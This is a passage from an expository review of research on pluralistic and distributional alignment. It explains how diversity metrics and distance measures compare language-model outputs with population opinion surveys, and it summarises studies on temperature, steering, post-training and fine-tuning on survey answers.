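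Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this problem with nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four answers per prompt. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Most prompts concerned two dimensions of the World Values Survey: secular and rational versus traditional and religious values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security.

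The participants' average choices centred on the balanced answers, with many people on every side. Then 21 language models generated free-form replies to the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o classified the replies. In English, almost all the models had average scores in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of participants had scores in the range the models covered.

Some of the spread among people must be chance, because each score averages a modest number of choices and people are inconsistent. But chance can't explain why 21 models from different developers all fall on the same side of the typical participant. The judge agreed with the labels on the hand-picked answers 80% to 91% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a difference this large.

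Zhang, Milli and colleagues next looked at sets of four answers, the usual number in preference collection. When they sampled the four independently at a temperature of 1, a set included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged over models. They then told the model to write all four in a single response and "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because an answer of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't say which values to include.

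To test whether this affects learning, they took the prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers produced by prompting the one Llama model differently. In each set, the GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best fitted a given value, such as traditional. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the versions from before fine-tuning on that value only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the negatively correlated set won about 70% to 90% of the time.

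The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, and no people took part in the experiment. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the candidates, because the judge's errors were the same in all three conditions. But it doesn't show how well the models would have learned the preferences of actual traditionalists, whose choices also depend on length, tone and other things raters disagree about.

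The researchers collected Community Alignment for that purpose. It is a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, three of the four candidate answers are negatively correlated and the fourth is a default Llama answer. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinion splits on a single question. Raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

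Varied candidates can therefore be necessary for learning plural preferences. They have to include the views that the raters hold, though people can write the missing answers themselves instead of sampling them from the model. Four proposals to open the streets on dates that are prime numbers, odd numbers, square numbers or multiples of seven would differ from each other but still give a resident who holds C nothing to vote for. Showing everyone A, B and C is not sufficient either, because a city split 50/30/20 and one split 20/30/50 could receive the same candidates and differ only in their votes. If the developer then reduced those votes to one score per answer and trained with a light penalty, the model could still give only a single answer in each city.

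## Why varied samples need not match a population's opinions

Replies sampled from a model come from that model's own distribution, which need not match the opinions of a population. A developer who samples a thousand replies to the street question and finds many for each of A, B and C could mistake them for a poll of the city, but this variety doesn't show that the model has picked up the city's divisions. Drawing more replies only gives a better estimate of the model's distribution.

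The argument has three premises:

1. A diversity score, such as entropy, depends only on the model's own distribution over answers.
2. Whether a model matches a population depends on two distributions, the model's and the population's.
3. Many distributions have the same diversity score, but only one of them can match a given population.

So we cannot tell from the diversity score whether the model matches the residents' opinions. This also holds if we keep the model fixed and change the city. If opinion in the city reversed, so that 20% held A and 50% held C, the toy model Lottery's distance from the residents would rise from zero to 0.3, while its diversity would stay the same.

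The third premise has an exception at maximum entropy. Only equal shares reach that maximum, so a model with maximum entropy matches a population that splits exactly evenly. But a developer would need a survey to know that the population splits evenly.

### The right variety with the wrong opinions

The collision probability of a distribution $P$ is the sum of its squared shares:

$$C(P) = \sum_y P(y)^2$$

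For the residents it is 0.38, so two residents picked at random hold the same position 38% of the time. The inverse, $1/0.38 \approx 2.6$, is another effective number of answers, since 2.6 equally common answers would collide equally often. The table compares four models with the residents:

| Model's shares of A/B/C | Entropy | Collision probability | Distance from the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
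| 50/30/20 | 1.49 bits | 0.38 | 0 |
| 20/30/50 | 1.49 bits | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 33/33/33 | 1.58 bits | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 60/30/10 | 1.30 bits | 0.46 | 0.1 |

The second model reverses the residents' shares. Two of its replies agree exactly as often as two residents do, but half of its replies argue for the city's least popular position. The third model, the target of some methods for raising diversity, is more diverse than the public, but a sixth of its probability would have to move to match the residents' shares. The last model is the most repetitive of the four, yet it is closer to the residents' shares than the second and third models are.

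Adding more diversity scores doesn't solve the problem. Entropy, collision probability and any other score that ignores which answer has which share are the same for all six ways of assigning 50%, 30% and 20% to A, B and C. Some World Values Survey questions have a ten-point scale. If the ten shares all differ, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign them, only one of which matches the population's opinions.

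Some of these assignments can be distinguished with scores that compare meanings. Suppose A and B count as half alike, because both expand the car-free streets, and C counts as unlike either. The average similarity is then 0.53 between two residents' positions and 0.44 between two replies from the reversed model. But a model that swaps only the shares of A and B, giving 30/50/20, also scores 0.53, even though its distance from the residents is 0.2.

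### What temperature can correct

Raising the temperature can bring a model closer to a population when the model ranks the answers in the same order as the population does. Suppose a model must reply with one letter and chooses A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. At a temperature of 2, these shares become 52%, 28% and 20%, and the model's distance from the residents falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

It works much less well for a model that answers C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each:

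| Temperature | Shares of A/B/C | Collision probability | Distance from the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/10/80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 20.7/20.7/58.6 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 2.84 | 24.5/24.5/51.0 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 30.9/30.9/38.1 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Limit as temperature rises | 33.3/33.3/33.3 | 0.33 | 0.167 |

At a temperature of 2.84, this model's answers are exactly as diverse as the residents', but their distance from the residents' answers is 0.31. Higher temperatures reduce the distance further, but never below 0.167, the limit it approaches as the model's answers become evenly split among the three positions. C remains the model's most common answer at every temperature, although it is the residents' least common. The model also starts with equal probabilities for A and B, so they stay equal at every temperature. Skobelev and colleagues prove more generally that changing the temperature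 can reproduce a population's shares only if those shares are proportional to some power of the model's probabilities.

With longer answers, a higher temperature can reduce variety, because it acts on each token separately. In an example from Skobelev and colleagues, a model stops immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. Two of its answers are identical 16% of the time. A very high temperature makes stopping and continuing equally likely, so the short answer becomes more common and the chance of two identical answers rises to 25%.

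### The implication that does hold

If a model's distribution equals the population's, every diversity score must agree as well. Skobelev and colleagues extend this to near matches. For a population's distribution $p$ and a model's distribution $q$, they prove that

$$\lvert C(q) - C(p) \rvert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

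This is the same KL divergence used as a penalty in reinforcement learning, but here the population's distribution is the first argument. It measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the true share of each answer would. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the population is designed to reduce it.

A collision is an event involving two independent answers, so its probabilities under the model and the population differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over *pairs* of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the divergence between these pair distributions. Because the answers are independent, this divergence is twice that for a single answer, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

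For the model with shares of 70/20/10, the divergence is 0.092, so the gap can be at most 0.30 by the theorem. The actual gap is $0.54 - 0.38 = 0.16$. As the divergence approaches zero, the gap must too.

A small collision gap does not guarantee a small divergence. The reversed model has a collision gap of exactly zero, but its divergence from the residents is 0.27 and its total variation distance is 0.3. A model that matches the residents' opinions therefore has the right amount of variety, but a developer cannot infer a match from variety alone.

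The theorem is also less useful for long answers. Two collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem's limit on the difference rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 1. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so at an average of 0.01 per token it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph.

### How errors can cancel

Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with a population using the *collision ratio*, $R = C(q)/C(p)$. A ratio of 1 means the model is as diverse as the population. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and at $R = 2$ the model has half as many effective answers as the population. A ratio below 1 means the model is over-dispersed.

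To explain how fine-tuning can lead to either result, they imagine a developer fine-tuning a model many times, each time on a new sample from the population. The average collision gap is the sum of three parts. The first is the *variance* between the resulting models, which comes from random differences in training, such as which people were in each sample. The second is the *squared bias*, which measures the error that remains after averaging the models. Both can only make the models more repetitive. The third is positive if the bias favours answers that are already common in the population, and negative if it moves probability from common answers to rare ones. If it is negative enough, the models become over-dispersed.

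A simple program that copies the answer shares in a random sample of ten residents shows the effect of variance. Its shares would be right on average over many samples, but each sample would over-represent some answers by chance, and the average collision ratio would be 1.16. The formula behind this figure doesn't apply to neural networks, where training on one question also affects the answers to others.

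In the reversed model, the other two parts cancel. The model gives A 30 percentage points less than the residents do and C 30 points more, so the squared bias is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. Because the error moves probability from the most common position to the rarest, the third part is $2 \times (0.2 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.3) = -0.18$. These two parts sum to zero, so the large error does not change the collision probability.

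To check that both kinds of error occur, Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Among models that started from random settings, those trained on the least data were over-dispersed, while most of those trained on more data were too repetitive.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues also tested four language models on questions from two US opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and from the World Values Survey (WVS). Two models were from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and all had at most about 4 billion parameters. Each prompt described a member of a demographic group, such as a woman of a certain age, region and education, and asked for the letter of one answer. The researchers used the probabilities the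 model gave each letter to calculate its collision probability, then compared this with how often two respondents from the same group gave the same answer. They did this for about 34,500 pairs of question and group.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too repetitive on every survey, with median collision ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on individual respondents' answers. Fine-tuning on only a few examples made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio on the GSS to as high as 2.22. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey stayed within 10% of 1.

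An appendix to the paper reports how closely the models matched the shares of each answer. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance ranged from 0.318 to 0.763 across the twelve pairings of model and survey. Qwen3.5-2B had almost exactly the right median diversity, but its median distance from the groups it was supposed to represent was still at least 0.318.

Part of this misfit came from differences in diversity on individual questions. A median ratio near 1 can hide these differences because questions on which the model is too repetitive can offset those on which it is too varied. The median absolute collision gap was at least 0.074 in every pairing. The rest of the misfit came from the model favoring different answers than the population did, even with the right amount of variety, as the reversed model does.

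After fine-tuning on all the data, the median distance fell to between 0.057 and 0.109. Diversity and fit improved together because the training examples showed which answers people in each group gave. Making the model more varied without those examples could have brought its collision ratio to 1 while leaving the distance large. Even after full training, the collision gap was only a rough guide to fit, since its correlation with the divergence across questions and groups was between 0.26 and 0.46.

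These distances include the people whose answers the models learned from. For held-out respondents, whose answers the researchers used neither to train the models nor to monitor training, the median distance fell from between 0.380 and 0.799 to between 0.187 and 0.282. Some of the remaining distance is noise, because a group needed only five held-out answers to be included. Even a model that matched the car-free city perfectly would be about 0.25 away, on average, from a random sample of five residents. A more serious limit is that the test used the same questions as the training, so the experiment doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would match people's answers to a new question.

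### Programs that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues used programming as an example of over-dispersion. Their population was a set of accepted Python solutions to contest problems from the CodeNet dataset. Whole programs are rarely exact copies of each other, so the researchers replaced the collision probability with the average structural similarity between two programs. To measure similarity, they converted each program to a tree and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another.

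The two Gemma models were too repetitive, but the two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more than people's did, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84. More variety would have taken the Qwen models further from the human programmers. Fine-tuning on human solutions raised their ratios to 0.92 and 1.00.

The figures for the Qwen models are uncertain because only 43% and 14% of their original outputs were valid Python, and the comparison leaves out the rest. The models' default settings also differed, so the experiment can't show that one family is inherently more varied than the other. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether a program solves the problem. Some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes, while the human solutions had all been accepted as correct.

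### Widening the range of opinions in simulations

Researchers and companies also use language models to simulate focus groups and surveys, and often try to make the simulated opinions more varied. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared several ways of increasing this variety on seven chat models, using 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. A language model broke each response into separate opinions, and the main score was the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

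The first step, telling a model to answer as, for example, an elementary school teacher, made the biggest difference. It raised the score by between 0.03 and 0.08, from about 0.6. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and reduced the score for three of the seven models. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most about 0.004, and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015.

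Simulated people also gave more varied opinions when they each answered two neutral follow-up questions, or held a group discussion of five, than when they gave single answers. The two formats also produced different opinions from each other. On average, 79% of the opinion clusters from one had no close counterpart in the other, compared with about 30% when Yao randomly split the opinions from a single condition in half. However, the discussions tended towards agreement. Giving the participants full biographies increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% with single answers but only 15% in a discussion.

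Yao didn't compare any of this with the opinions of a real population. In a small human check, people saw 42 pairs of responses without knowing how the model had produced them, and said which response in each pair contained the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the response based on an occupation alone in 38% of judgments and the one with added demographic details in 29%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They were judging breadth, not whether anyone holds the views or how many people do. Yao acknowledges that the scores don't measure how common each viewpoint is and that implausible or irrelevant opinions could raise them.

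Simulated people chosen for variety also need not hold views in the same proportions as the population. Yao used 20 characters picked for variety, including six Democrats, six Republicans and a libertarian, and doesn't claim they represent the United States. Suppose a developer did the same for the street question, with equal numbers of characters who would hold A, B and C. Even if every character answered faithfully, the pooled answers would be split evenly, at a distance of 0.167 from the residents' answers. To correct this, the developer would have to weight the characters by how common their views are among residents, which again requires a survey.

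### Low diversity as a warning

Diversity is still worth measuring, because a model that always gives the same answer can't represent a divided city. The total variation distance between such a model and a population is one minus the share of people who give that answer, so for the residents it is at least 0.5. Smaller differences in diversity are informative too. Because a collision involves two answers, the collision gap can be at most twice the total variation distance, so a gap of 0.2 in either direction means the distance is at least 0.1.

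But the warning applies only when the population is divided. If 95% of residents held A, 3% B and 2% C, a model that always answered A would be at distance 0.05. A developer who tried to fix its repetitiveness by making all three answers equally common would increase the distance to 0.62. Yao calls diversity necessary but not sufficient for simulating a population, but it is necessary only where people disagree.

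High diversity is no more informative by itself. Wu and Bodhwani point out that high entropy may reflect real disagreement among people or uncertainty unrelated to what they think. A model that can't interpret a question may give widely varying answers even though everyone in the population would answer the same way.

The check is most useful when a developer knows that a question is contested but has no figures for how many people hold each view. If a model gives the same answer about abortion 50 times out of 50, it cannot match opinion in a country that is deeply divided on the subject, whichever side it takes. The developer learns very little from varied answers, because the model may still give the minority's answer more often than the majority's. A developer who has a survey of the same question doesn't need to rely on diversity, because the survey shows how many people chose each answer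 as well as how divided they are.

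## Measuring and training a match with a population

To test whether a model matches a population, researchers choose the population and a survey of it, obtain the model's distribution over the same answers, and compute a distance between the model's distribution and the population's. Each of these choices can change the result.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew Research Center surveys on religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories. Pew had published the questions only in English, so the researchers hired translators and prompted the models in local languages too. They also applied Pew's statistical weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. They report that the models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but not on religion, and did worst on the views of religious minorities.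 Prompting in a local language narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The same models would have looked much better on a survey with no questions about religion.

### Three distances

Total variation distance can be small even when a model leaves out an answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a subgroup chooses three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, while a model gives them in shares of 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one respondent in ten chose. A model with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would be at the same distance and still give all three answers.

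The KL divergence from the people to the first model is infinite, because people chose an answer to which the model gives zero probability. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* stays finite by comparing both distributions with their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Some papers report its square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so readers have to check which one a figure refers to.

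*Wasserstein distance* takes account of the order of the answers. It measures how much probability has to move and how far. For $n$ evenly spaced answers, the version scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

$$W(P, Q) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lvert F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \rvert,$$

where $F(k)$ is the combined share of the first $k$ answers. Many papers report $1 - W$ and call it the *alignment score*. The table compares three models with the subgroup's 70/20/10:

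| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30/0 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.05 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 80/20/0 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.10 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is more than five times as large when an answer is missing, but 0.057 is still low, and a reader who saw only that number wouldn't guess that an answer was missing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking for missing answers separately. Wasserstein distance is the same for the first two models and larger for the third, because the third moves the missing 10% to the opposite end of the scale.

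Wasserstein distance can also penalize a compromise answer too little. If half a city holds A and half holds C, a model that always argues for B, a compromise nobody holds, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, the same as a model that always argues for A. Their total variation distances are 1 for the model that argues for B and 0.5 for the one that argues for A. For answers without a natural order, such as a list of religions, using Wasserstein distance also requires someone to decide how far apart the answers are.

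### Errors that cancel

If a model's errors on different groups cancel when the groups are combined, no measure of distance from the whole population will detect them. The model in the earlier example, which reverses the opinions of two equal groups, has a distance of 0 from the whole population but 0.6 from each group.

The remedy is to compare the model with each group, but small groups give noisy estimates. If a group is evenly split between two answers, even a perfect model will differ from a random sample of ten members by 0.12 on average, and from a sample of 1,000 by 0.013.

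Comparing a model with each group separately can miss errors in the differences between groups. If 60% of one country and 40% of another choose A, a model that gives 50% for both is off by only 10 percentage points for each, but it shows no difference between them. Wu and Bodhwani cite a metric, Cultural Divergence Preservation, that measures whether a model understates or exaggerates such differences.

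### Three ways to read a model's distribution

Besides reading the probabilities of the option letters or counting repeated replies, researchers can ask the model to write a percentage for each option.

*Option probabilities* take a single query and have no sampling noise, but the developer has to make them available, and they describe a one-letter answer that few users request. *Repeated samples* work with any model and with full-length replies, but they require many queries and some method of sorting the replies. *Stated percentages* take little compute and need no special access. But a model that can describe a distribution often can't sample from it, as the repetitive survey personas in an earlier section showed. For example, it may write "A: 50%" but argue for A more or less often than that.

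The methods can give very different results. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys. For the strongest model in each of five families, with no group named in the prompt, the average alignment score was 80.1% with stated percentages and 64.0% with repeated samples. Asking each question in five wordings instead of repeating it gave 64.1%. Part of the gap comes from the sampling. They drew only five answers per question, so every share was a multiple of 20%, and they used a temperature of 0.7, which favours the most likely answers.

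Much of this work builds on the benchmark in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). The benchmark's questions come from US and international opinion surveys and from a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read each of 235 books. In the paper's tests, the percentages that models stated fitted people's answers better than the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, which were too concentrated on one or two options.

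### Stated percentages and actual answers

Answers that match people better do not necessarily describe the model better. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) treat the probabilities a model assigns to answer options as its behaviour, and the percentages it states as its knowledge of a group's opinions. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on questions from the World Values Survey. One prompt told the model to answer as a typical respondent from a given country, and they recorded the probability of each option's letter. Another told it to write the percentage of that country's respondents who would choose each option.

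On an average of 37% of the questions across the three models, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one with the highest probability. On these questions, a user who received the model's most likely answer would never see the option that its stated percentages ranked as most popular.

The stated percentages nevertheless scored better, with alignment scores between 0.843 and 0.875 across 66 countries and regions, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the option probabilities. To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared only the top answers, giving full marks when a model's top answer was also the country's and partial marks for a near miss. Both readings averaged 0.79 on this measure, so the stated percentages scored better overall because they matched the spread of opinion more closely, not because they were better at identifying the most popular answer.

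Liu and colleagues measured the spread by dividing entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means one certain answer and 1 means equal shares. These figures come from prompts that named no country:

| Distribution | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| People | 0.766 |
| Stated percentages | 0.827 to 0.871 |
| Option probabilities | 0.168 to 0.514 |

The stated percentages are flatter than people's opinions, and the option probabilities are much more concentrated. When the public is divided, a flat distribution can score well even if it contains no information about that public.

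This explains an odd result for Mongolia. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how well OLMo's stated percentages matched their survey answers, again without naming a country in the prompt. Mongolia came second, although OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so equal percentages for every option would have scored 0.863, compared with the model's 0.888.

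| Country | OLMo's score | Score of equal shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The model is almost as close to Mongolia as to the United States, but the last column shows that it beats a flat guess, which gives every answer an equal share, by nearly four times as much for the United States. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's opinions really resemble Mongolians', and Mongolia ranked lower with the other five models they tested, between 8th and 26th. Still, an alignment score means little without the flat guess's score for comparison.

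Their remedy is to average the two readings. Training sets the weight so that the average usually has the same top answer as the option probabilities. Suppose a model's option probabilities for the street question are 15% for A, 80% for B and 5% for C, but the percentages it states match the residents' true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Giving the option probabilities a weight of 0.3 produces 39.5%, 45% and 15.5%. B is the top answer, as in the model's actual answers, and the distance from the residents' true shares is 0.15, compared with 0 for the stated percentages and 0.5 for the option probabilities.

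Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the average total variation distance from people rose from 0.288 to 0.338. OLMo's ranking of Mongolia fell from second to tenth.

The average is a useful summary for researchers, but it isn't clear who should act on it. Users of the model in the street example would still read an argument for B about 80% of the time. The stated percentages would give a better estimate of public opinion, and sampling the replies would better show what users will read.

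### Before and after post-training

Many of these tests go back to two datasets from 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from about 1,500 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, a US survey. In two model families, they found that the opinions of versions with alignment training were less similar to the US public's than those of versions without it. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The models they tested concentrated their probability on a few options for questions where people's answers varied widely. All of these models had been through alignment training, so the study couldn't show whether the training was the cause.

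Sorensen and colleagues compared versions from before and after post-training directly. They used GlobalOpinionQA, with the United States, Japan and Germany as target populations, and a personality test of 120 questions with a global population. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from people for the United States and the personality test, averaged over five prompts:

| Model | US opinion, before | US opinion, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
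|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Post-training increased the distance in every comparison except GPT-3's on the personality test. The direction of the results was the same for Japan and Germany as for the United States. The size of the effect varied. The distance hardly changed for GPT-3 on US opinion, and it rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 for Alpaca, another version of LLaMA. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about both GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm that the "after" model was trained from the "before" model.

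The "before" models weren't good matches either. Every model, before and after training, was further from the opinions of both Japan and the United States than the two countries are from each other, which is a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.26.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the distance increased because pre-training rewards a model for predicting each continuation as often as people write it, at least people who write on the internet, while later training does not. But post-training also reduced entropy, and the Mongolian case shows that a flat distribution can score well against a divided public simply because it is flat. The distance could therefore have increased because models favour different answers than before or because the same preferences became sharper, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

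### Advice on questions that divide people

Survey questions differ from what people usually ask a chatbot. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They derived the dilemmas from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. In one, a manager who shares their team's fear of layoffs asks whether to admit it. Ten people chose the action they thought was better for each dilemma. Each model wrote 20 free-form replies at a temperature of 1, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended.

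With only two actions, the total variation distance is the difference between the share of people and the share of replies that favour one of them. When people were about evenly divided, many models were close to the maximum possible distance of 0.5. On average, more than 91% of a model's replies recommended the same action. Chance alone would produce much less agreement, since the more frequent side in 20 tosses of a fair coin comes up 59% of the time on average.

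Different models also tended to recommend the same action. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models by different developers, average agreement never fell below 83%, compared with 62% for ten coin tosses. Someone who consulted a second chatbot would therefore rarely get the opposite recommendation, even on a dilemma that divides people evenly.

The researchers instructed the models to commit to one action, so the figures don't describe a chatbot that is free to discuss both actions. They also call the comparison a diagnostic and don't claim that an assistant should advise people in proportion to public opinion.

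Matching the majority's direction is a weaker requirement, and models sometimes failed that too. Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some frontier models leaned the other way in 15% to 20% of cases. In one case, someone had spotted a five-minute flash sale on a trip to Iceland. All ten people advised checking work schedules and savings first, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

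The study also adds to doubts about models' self-reports. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in dilemmas without a clear consensus.

### Correcting the output

The simplest way to use survey data is to leave the model unchanged and correct its distribution afterwards. Kambhatla and colleagues do this with regression. Suppose a model gives shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% to four levels of trust in doctors, while people's actual shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each level provides one training pair, such as 60% and 25% for the first. From many such pairs, the regression learns to estimate the human share from the model's share. The researchers then apply it to new questions and rescale the estimates to sum to 100%.

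The correction raised the alignment score in 94.8% of combinations of survey, model and method, and the average gain was 16.3 percentage points. One to ten survey questions with known answers were often enough to train it.

The detailed results make the gain less impressive. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, the corrected score was exactly 80.3% in nine of the 15 combinations of main model and method. Before the correction, those nine scores ranged from 46.5% to 75.3%. Identical scores from such different starting points suggest that the regression had learned to output the same shares whatever the model's distribution was, as a rule that gives every option an equal share would. The method is also limited because the regression receives only the share, and neither the question nor the option, so two options with equal shares in the model's distribution always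 stay equal. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that correcting each option separately may smooth the distributions too much.

The average also doesn't show that some groups' scores fell. With stated percentages, the score for Central Africa rose from 69.7% to 81.1%, averaged over five models, while the score for Northern Europe fell from 86.2% to 84.1%. Scores generally rose for groups that the models had matched poorly and fell slightly for those they had matched best. Few of the changes for individual groups were statistically significant.

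### Training on survey answers

Other researchers change the model itself. Wu and Bodhwani name SubPOP, which provides survey answers from many subgroups and trains models on the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most popular one. The usual training objective needs just one change for this. For a question with human shares $P$, the model's probabilities $Q$ should minimize

$$-\sum_y P(y)\,\ln Q(y).$$

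This sum equals the entropy of $P$ plus the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$. Training can't change the entropy, so the sum is smallest when $Q$ equals $P$. For the street question, the minimum is at 50%, 30% and 20%. If the developer used only the majority answer as the label, the minimum would be at 100% for A.

Skobelev and colleagues had shown that this kind of training brings models close to the answers of survey respondents, but they tested it on the questions used in training. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, held out 15% of the questions in OpinionQA. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and measured the mean Wasserstein distance from the US public:

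| Model | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned, on training questions | 0.12 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The small difference between unseen and training questions is good evidence that the model didn't merely memorize answers. The method in the last row isn't a practical alternative, because finding the best temperature for a question requires knowing how people answered it. But in the second row, a single adjustment, made without knowledge of any topic, achieves more than half of the improvement. Fine-tuning may have partly just taught the model to be less certain.

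The same caution applies to transfer between topics. Jo fine-tuned the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. Results improved for nearly every combination. The largest gains were from COVID-19 and politics to trust in institutions, and from technology to the culture surrounding technology. He attributes these gains to links between people's opinions on related topics. That is plausible for the largest gains, but a general reduction in the model's certainty would also help on unrelated topics.

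Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books (49 said magazines, 43 newspapers and 4 road signs). On unseen questions, the average total variation distance fell by 0.07, to 0.67. The original model produced none of the human answers for about 30% of the questions, and the fine-tuned model produced none for 20%.

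Both kinds of training had side effects. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on nearly all the topics that Jo plotted from a general knowledge test. Training on *Family Feud* improved its general knowledge but damaged its creative writing. The model left about one in three short stories unfinished and regularly stopped after the first half of a joke ("Why did the scarecrow win an award?"). Larger models may be less affected.

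All of these methods also rely on surveys that become outdated. A model trained to match the public's views in 2019 will keep expressing those views until someone retrains it.

### What a perfect match would not give

Even a model that matched the population with no error would show each user a single draw, as the toy model Lottery does. Suppose 60% of people would tell the frightened manager to hide the fear and 40% would say to admit it. A manager who asked a perfectly matched assistant twice would get contradictory advice 48% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. Matching a population is a more suitable target when the model stands in for that population, for example to try out a survey before sending it to people.

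A perfect match would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues suggest dropping unreasonable answers, which works for a view that 5% of people hold. But if 70% of a city's landlords would refuse tenants of a certain religion, a model matched to them would defend the refusal in seven replies out of ten. A test of reasonableness based on public support wouldn't exclude that view. The developer would have to exclude it on grounds that can't come from the survey, such as the law or a judgement about harm.

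## Adopting a viewpoint when asked

A model that matched the city's opinions exactly would argue for C in one reply out of five, so a resident who wanted the case for C would have to ask five times on average. Steering is more direct because the resident names the viewpoint and the model answers from it. The model is steerable if its answers change, but the new answers may be no closer to what people with that viewpoint think.

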